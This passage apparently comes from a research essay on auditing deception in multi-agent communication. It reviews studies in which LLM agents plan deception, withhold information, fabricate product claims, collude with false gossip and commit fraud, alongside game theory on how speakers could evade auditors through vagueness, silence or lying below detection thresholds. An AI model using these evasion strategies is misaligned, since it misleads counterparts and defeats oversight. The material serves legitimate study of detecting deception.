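In the master's thesis *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) studied agents that could stay silent. Four copies of GPT-5.4 spent ten rounds gathering food, water and gold in a world with four regions. A shared settlement used one unit each of food and water per round and would die if either ran out. Agents could see only what happened in their own region, so they depended on each other for news from elsewhere.

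In each round, an agent first wrote a plan that only the researchers could read. It could then send one public message and one private message to another agent. After reading the messages it received, it moved, gathered resources, delivered them to the settlement or stayed put. The instructions never mentioned deception or honesty. In one set of 50 games, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive, and in another it was to end up with the most resources. A third set mixed these two goals with a goal of visiting every region.

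Shi compared each message with what its sender had seen. A message counted as deceptive if it made something up, wrongly reported that nothing had happened, or was vaguer than the sender's knowledge allowed. For example, reporting "some" food after seeing five or more units counted as deceptive. A language model then compared each agent's plan with its messages to judge whether the agent had planned to deceive. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, reports the same main results.

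| | All cooperative | Mixed goals | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Deceptive public messages | 24.9% | 18.6% | 16.3% |
| Deceptive private messages | 40.3% | 27.9% | 43.7% |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Share of those without a deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

The cooperative agents' high rate is partly due to the definition used. An agent that passed on a teammate's true report was counted as making it up, because the agent had not seen the region itself. Cooperative agents also sent about twice as many messages as competitive ones. Most of the cooperative agents' deceptive messages appeared with no sign of deception in the plan, which looks more like careless reporting than scheming.

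In all three sets of games, private messages were deceptive more often than public ones. Shi suggests that the agents behaved as if they were more accountable for public messages. Alternatively, they may have used private messages more often to pass on secondhand news, which the rules would count as invented. The totals are small, with 231 private messages in the cooperative games, 111 in the mixed games and 87 in the competitive ones. The results support checking private channels closely, but the study did not compare what an agent told different recipients, so it does not show how many lies that comparison would expose.

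The competitive agents mostly deceived by withholding information. Across 2,000 agent-rounds, they planned deception in about 493, and in about 458 of those they sent no deceptive message, either saying nothing or sending a true but incomplete report. Checking each message individually would miss all of these. Comparing channels would help only if the agent had told someone else what it was hiding, for example by reporting gold to one ally and not to another.

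Some of this silence may not have been deception. Nobody had asked the agents to share what they found, and an agent competing for gold has an ordinary reason to keep a discovery to itself. Silence misleads people when they have reason to expect news, as Alder would if the café had promised to tell it before changing suppliers. The results also come from a single model, which was run with little reasoning and is now well behind the newest models.

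### What an auditor can do about vague wording

The simplest response to a vague promise is to ask which action would break it. If the candidate who offered "some tokens" answers that giving none would break its promise, the voter knows it has been promised at least one. If the candidate cannot name any action, it has not promised anything. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier negotiation exercise about a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who did not ask directly never heard about the fault. They write that people are generally far more likely to reveal a problem when asked directly, although some lie.

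In the researchers' final experiment, people imagined misleading a car buyer with true statements. Those whose buyer had asked directly about the engine rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the others. A language model may not share this discomfort, and nothing binds it to answer truthfully. A false answer would still give the auditor a definite claim to compare with the model's other conversations, but an auditor who has only old messages cannot ask the question.

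A counterpart can also ask the agent to restate a claim or promise with dates and amounts. If the promise is conditional, the agent should say who decides whether the condition has been met, and by when. Specific wording makes conflicts easier to find, but the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggests that it may also produce more lies. When the value was intermediate, leaders falsely called it high 63% of the time if they had to name one value and 28% of the time if they could be vague. The extra lies might help an auditor who can compare them with other statements, but they would harm a counterpart who believes them.

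Honest speakers may not have a precise answer. If pressed for a delivery date, a supplier waiting for a shipment might guess and then appear to have broken a promise. It would be better to let the supplier give a range of dates, or say what it is waiting for and when it expects to know more.

When the wording stays vague, the auditor can compare what the speaker led each recipient to expect. Suppose the candidate tells three voters, "I'll look after you," and the auditor asks each voter separately how many tokens they expect. If each says 4, they expect 12 tokens in total, more than the candidate will have. This method can also catch true but misleading statements, like the land buyer's remark about residential property, and hints that only the recipient had enough context to understand.

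People can expect too much without having been misled, or exaggerate afterwards to get a better deal. The auditor should therefore look for the words that created the expectation, and could ask neutral readers what they would conclude from the same conversation. The two sides will often disagree about who was at fault. In the online land negotiations, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8.

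The auditor can also track how often a speaker's messages contain no checkable commitment. Differences in this rate between counterparts or topics are more informative than the overall rate. If the café gives Birch exact dates and quantities but tells Alder only that it "values the relationship", the auditor has a reason to ask Alder what it thinks the café has promised. The count can also include unanswered questions, which would catch some of the silence that a message-by-message check misses.

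Even a clear pattern of vagueness is weak evidence of deception. In the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, leaders who were free to be vague named several values or sent a blank message in 40% of rounds with an intermediate value, 33% of rounds with a low value and 19% of rounds with a high value. Slightly more than half of their vague messages therefore came in rounds where they had no intermediate value to hide.

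## How the prospect of comparison changes what agents say

The methods described so far treat the speaker's messages as fixed, but a speaker may change them if it knows they will be compared. It may become more honest, tell everyone the same lie, or say less. Game theory offers some predictions about which response to expect, and researchers have tested a few of these predictions on people and on language models.

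### One statement to two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when two counterparts can believe a speaker who talks to each of them privately, and when they can believe one who addresses them together. In their model, the world is in one of two states, and only the speaker knows which. After hearing from the speaker, each counterpart picks one of two actions and wants it to suit the true state. The speaker's messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, but the speaker cares which actions the counterparts pick.

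One of their examples is a firm that deals with a bond-rating agency and a labor union. The firm wants the agency to think its profits are high (state 1) and the union to think they are low (state 2). The invented figures below show what the firm gains if a counterpart believes "high" instead of "low".

| True profits | Gain with the agency (Q) | Gain with the union (R) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
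| High (state 1) | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Low (state 2) | +1 | −3 | −2 |

In private, the firm always does better by telling the agency "high" and the union "low". Both know this, so neither learns anything. If the firm has to make a single public statement, it considers its total payoff from both. Saying "high" gains it 2 points when profits are high and loses it 2 when they are low, so it tells the truth and both counterparts can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. The firm is tempted to lie to the agency when profits are low and to the union when they are high, but each time it has a stronger reason to be honest with the other counterpart.

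In general, let v₁ and v₂ be what the speaker gains in states 1 and 2 if Q believes the truth instead of the opposite, and let w₁ and w₂ be what the speaker gains if R does. In the example, v₁ = 3, v₂ = −1, w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3. The speaker can be credible to Q in private only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and to R only if neither w₁ nor w₂ is. The speaker can be credible in public only if neither v₁ + w₁ nor v₂ + w₂ is negative. A speaker with no reason to lie to either counterpart in private therefore has no reason to lie to both in public, but the reverse does not follow.

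### How a second audience can spoil honest talk

Farrell and Gibbons also describe the opposite case, which they call *subversion*. They suggest that someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less honest if the candidate will read it. Suppose the writer wants the employer to choose well but doesn't want to offend the candidate. The table, again with invented figures, shows what the writer gains by calling the candidate strong instead of weak.

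| The candidate is really | Gain with the employer | Gain with the candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Weak | −2 | +3 | +1 |

The writer of a recommendation letter tells the employer the truth if the letter is confidential. But if the candidate will read it too, the writer calls every candidate strong, and the employer learns nothing from the letter. Farrell and Gibbons expect something similar at summit meetings, where leaders might posture for voters at home if every negotiating statement were made public.

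With two states, speaking publicly can prevent honest communication with one counterpart but never with both. This result may depend on the model's simplicity. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the speaker three possible types and found cases where the speaker could inform its counterparts in private but say nothing credible in public.

### The theory in the laboratory

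Battaglini and Makarov (2014), in *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*, tested the model on people. The design and figures here come from the working paper of the same title (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010). The researchers recruited 48 Princeton students for four sessions of 12. In each round, the computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then told the receiver "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. The receiver chose between two actions, and both players earned points that depended on the coin and the action.

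The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, with new partners and roles each time. They then played 20 rounds in groups of three, in which one sender gave the same message to two receivers. Each three-person game combined two of the earlier two-person games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a second receiver. In the mutual-discipline game, for example, the sender had an incentive always to say "Tails" with one receiver alone, and always to say "Heads" with the other alone. With both receivers present, a sender they both believed would earn 30 points for telling the truth and 20 for lying.

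The theory predicts that 100% of messages will be true where honest talk is possible. Elsewhere it predicts 50%, because the messages should carry no information.

| Case | True messages, first receiver alone | True messages, second receiver alone | True messages, both in public | Predicted in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One receiver keeps the sender honest with the other | 96% | 72% | 92% | 100% |
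| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 50% |
| Honest with neither | 72% | 63% | 56% | 50% |

Senders responded to the second receiver in the predicted direction in every case. Mutual discipline had the largest effect. Subversion was weaker than predicted, since four in five messages were still true.

The private rounds always came first, so practice could explain some of the extra honesty in public. Practice is a poor explanation for the subversion result, where honesty fell in public. Each private figure is based on 72 messages and each public one on 64, and the same 48 people sent all the messages, so small differences mean little.

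Receivers did less well. In the subversion game, the receiver who had good reason to trust the sender in private acted on 97% of private messages but only 22% of public ones, although most of the public ones were true. In the game where one receiver kept the sender honest with the other, the other receiver acted on only 17% of messages, although 92% were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers considered only their own conflict with the sender and ignored the sender's relationship with the other receiver, which kept the sender honest. Such mistakes became rarer with experience. Counterparts may likewise be slow to believe a speaker that an audit has made honest.

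### From public talk to audited talk

When an agent's private statements are reliably compared, its incentives become more like those of a public speaker. If the firm tells the agency "high" and the union "low", an auditor who reads both channels will find the conflict. To avoid this, the firm has to tell both the same thing, and with the figures above, it would tell the truth. Contributions in the Hierarchical Game were higher with public messages, which is consistent with this, though nobody there was comparing the private ones.

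The letter writer could also avoid a conflict by telling both the employer and the candidate that the candidate is strong. The auditor would find nothing wrong, even though the audit had turned an honest letter into a false one. However, unlike a public speaker, a speaker under audit can say nothing to one of its counterparts. The writer can be frank with the employer and tell the candidate nothing, as long as the auditor keeps the letter confidential and does not count silence as a conflict.

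A firm can also stay silent when an audit would otherwise have led it to tell the truth. Suppose the agency assumes profits are high and the union assumes they are low when neither has any information. This can happen even if they agree on the odds, because the agency may worry more about underrating a healthy firm and the union about bankrupting a weak one. A firm that says nothing then gets what it wants from both. In state 1 it earns 3 points instead of the 2 it would get for telling the truth, and in state 2 it earns 1 instead of 0. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who wants to keep two candidates for one promotion and so tells neither who will get it.

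### When lying still pays

Audits are rarely certain to catch a lie. Let *G* be what the speaker gains from a lie that nobody detects and *L* what it loses if someone does, both compared with telling the truth. If the probability of detection is *d*, lying pays on average when

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* > 0, which is the same as *d* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. On average, a lie gains the speaker 2 points if the detection probability is 20% and loses the speaker 2 points if it is 30%.

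The auditor has to both see a conflict and recognize it. An auditor with access to half the channels sees only a quarter of two-channel conflicts, so if it recognizes 80% of those, *d* is 20%, and an agent still gains by lying. The auditor would need access to about 56% of the channels to reach the threshold. An auditor that cannot read everything also has to expect speakers to adapt to what it does read. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) provides algorithms for choosing an audit policy on a limited budget, assuming the agents will settle on the pattern of reports that is worst for the auditor.

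False flags weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest speaker suffers the same loss *L* with probability *f*, the threshold rises to (*G* + *fL*) / (*G* + *L*). With *f* = 5% and the other figures unchanged, the auditor has to catch about 29% of lies instead of 25%.

The calculation assumes that the speaker knows about the audit and roughly how likely it is, since a secret audit may catch lies but will not deter them.

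It also assumes that a speaker caught lying ends up worse off than if it had told the truth. If the only consequence is having to withdraw the lie, *L* is zero and the threshold is 100%, so lying is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of getting away with it.

An agent caught lying often loses future business, so the size of the loss depends on how much trade remains. Suppose a supplier that discovers a lie will stop trading with the buyer, and its trade is worth 10 points a month to the buyer. With three months of trade left, *L* is 30 and the threshold is 25%. With one month left the threshold is 50%, and on the last deal it is 100%. A Vending-Bench agent near the end of its simulated year therefore has little reason to worry about what its suppliers think of it.

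The prospect of repeated dealings does not deter agents from deceiving their counterparts if the counterparts ignore what they learn. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes markets in which GPT-5.1 agents played both sellers with expert knowledge and customers who had to trust them. The sellers got away with widespread fraud over repeated rounds because the customers seemed to decide mostly on price.

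### Whether language models respond to penalties

A language model may not work out that an audit makes lying unprofitable. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers described an audit policy to models and let them choose between truthful and distorted reports. When the researchers listed each report's expected payoff, the models almost always chose the report with the highest payoff. When the models had to infer the payoffs from the policy description, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where its payoff was highest. An operator who wants an audit to deter lying should therefore spell out the consequences.

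Penalties for deception may not be enough to make agents honest. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings in a competitive market. Even with fixed instructions to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims the models added to the listings were false. The researchers then lowered a seller's reputation score when customers complained, which reduced its sales. The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell sharply only when a seller whose score had dropped also received a short note that suggested it reconsider its recent behavior, without mentioning honesty. Sellers with no lasting memory of the lesson began fabricating again once their scores recovered, while those that kept it in memory stayed more honest.

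With memory, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two, compared with sellers that faced no penalty and received an irrelevant note. When told in the prompt that false claims would hurt sales, the models wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of their added claims were still false. All four models are well behind the newest ones, which may need less prompting to learn from a penalty.

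### Shared reports among agents

Counterparts can also punish a speaker themselves if they hear what it did to others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with ALIGN, a system in which language-model agents post public gossip about each other.

In the main game, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give another agent a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favor. With ALIGN, the recipient posts a message about what the donor did, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism, and future donors can read it. Each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. Refusing to give therefore saves *c* now but may cost *b* one round later. If the agent values a point in the next round at γ points today, cooperation can last when

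γ*b* ≥ *c*, or γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

This is the same trade-off as in the deterrence condition, with gossip providing the detection and future donors the penalty.

When the game had no fixed end, the eight models tested cooperated between 0% and 36% of the time without gossip and between 60% and 100% of the time with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode went from never cooperating to always cooperating. The weaker results varied widely across each model's five runs. When agents knew which round would be the last, reasoning models mostly did not cooperate even with gossip, as the theory predicts.

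Gossip can be false, so Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that never gave, praised each other and made up complaints about everyone else. Most models still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. An agent that has never dealt with the accused can't make this comparison. Zhu and colleagues warn that similar systems could spread defamation or unfairly exclude someone.

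ALIGN shows that shared reports can change behavior, but agents can cooperate more without becoming more honest. The agents in ALIGN also reported on actions they had seen themselves, whereas a counterpart who learns from an auditor that two promises conflict usually has to trust the auditor's interpretation.

In a second experiment, reported in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running GPT-5 mini competed for resources and announced whom they planned to attack. In some runs, each agent also saw how often its neighbors' past announcements had been true. The share of runs in which the agents exhausted their shared environment fell from 13% to zero, but they attacked each other about as often as before. Explicit permission to lie also left more of the environment intact, so the better outcomes are not evidence that the agents had become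 more truthful.

### What to do with a finding

An auditor that finds a likely deception has four main options. The best one depends on how soon someone will act on the false statement and how sure the auditor is.

| Response | Speed | Harm if the flag is false | What it reveals about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected counterparts | Fast enough to stop them relying on the statement | An honest speaker may lose trust or business for good | That the speaker told someone else something different |
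| Ask the speaker to correct itself | Depends on the speaker | Small, because it can explain | Nothing to the counterparts, but the speaker may learn which channels the auditor reads |
| Tell only the operator | Depends on the operator | Moderate, because the operator may restrict an honest agent | Counterparts' messages, if the operator could not already read them |
| Apply a penalty | Slow if the speaker gets a fair hearing | Large, and hard to reverse | Possibly the messages themselves, if the speaker contests the penalty |

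Asking the speaker first is usually sensible when there is time. It puts little burden on an honest agent and may fix the problem. But on its own it sets *L* close to zero, so a speaker could lie freely and apologize when caught. The auditor can keep a record of corrections and respond more severely to repeated ones.

In CICERO's game, England needed to know before the players submitted their orders, so there was little time. An auditor could have given France a few minutes to correct its offer and then told England not to rely on French support. It could have done this without quoting Germany's messages, although England might have guessed who else was involved. In a slower negotiation, the auditor could advise Alder to get the café's promise of exclusivity confirmed in writing. That advice does less damage if the flag is wrong.

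Telling only the operator works best for mistakes the operator wants to fix, and works poorly when the operator profits from the deception. For example, a business owner whose agent won a 40% discount with a false claim might prefer not to correct it.

Penalties deter deception more than other responses do, but they need the strongest evidence. In the earlier example, 49 of the auditor's 65 flags were false, so automatic penalties would have hit about three honest speakers for every deceptive one. Yang and colleagues reduced a similar problem by ignoring complaints up to a margin slightly above the rate that honest sellers would attract by chance. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but lost between 4% and 11% of them under the other penalties. A marketplace could wait to penalize a speaker until they had accumulated more conflicts than honest speakers normally do. However,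 a careful liar could stay within the margin, and the rule doesn't protect a liar's first few victims.

### Fewer promises, vaguer promises and less private bargaining

If any promise can lead to a flag, an agent has a reason to make fewer promises, including fewer useful ones. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play ten-round games with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The messages were non-binding, but they reduced how often agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised average payoffs in all four games. Two of the four models accounted for most of the drop in switching, so agents that already behave consistently might lose less by staying quiet.

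The choice of whom to audit can make this worse. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* calculates the most profitable report in 600 artificial cases. When the chance of an audit rose with the amount reported, hiding everything was most profitable in 26% to 40% of cases, depending on how the auditor scored the reports. When the chance did not depend on the report, telling the truth was always most profitable. Auditors of private channels should therefore pick some conversations at random, including those with few promises, instead of concentrating on the agents that make promises most often.

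A speaker can also lower the risk of detection by being vague. Suppose a plain lie gains 10 points if undetected and the auditor catches it 40% of the time, while a vague version gains 6 and is caught 5% of the time. If a detected speaker loses 30 points instead, the plain lie loses 6 points on average and the vague version gains 4.2. Catching plain lies more often would not change the average gain from the vague version, but asking follow-up questions about its wording could.

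Comparison can also interfere with bargaining that most negotiators consider fair. A buyer may tell Birch that it cannot pay more than $9 a kilo and then offer Cedar $10. The two statements conflict if the beans are the same, but many people would call the first an ordinary bluff. If an auditor reports the conflict, Birch learns that another seller was offered a better price, and the buyer may stop discussing its limits with anyone. The parties can avoid some of these problems by agreeing beforehand which statements the auditor will compare.

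Designers can also have agents discuss some subjects publicly and others privately. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) showed that a speaker can convey more information by combining public messages, which commit it to one story, with private ones, which it can adapt to each listener. For instance, a marketplace could require sellers to state their stock and any exclusive deals publicly, but keep price offers private.
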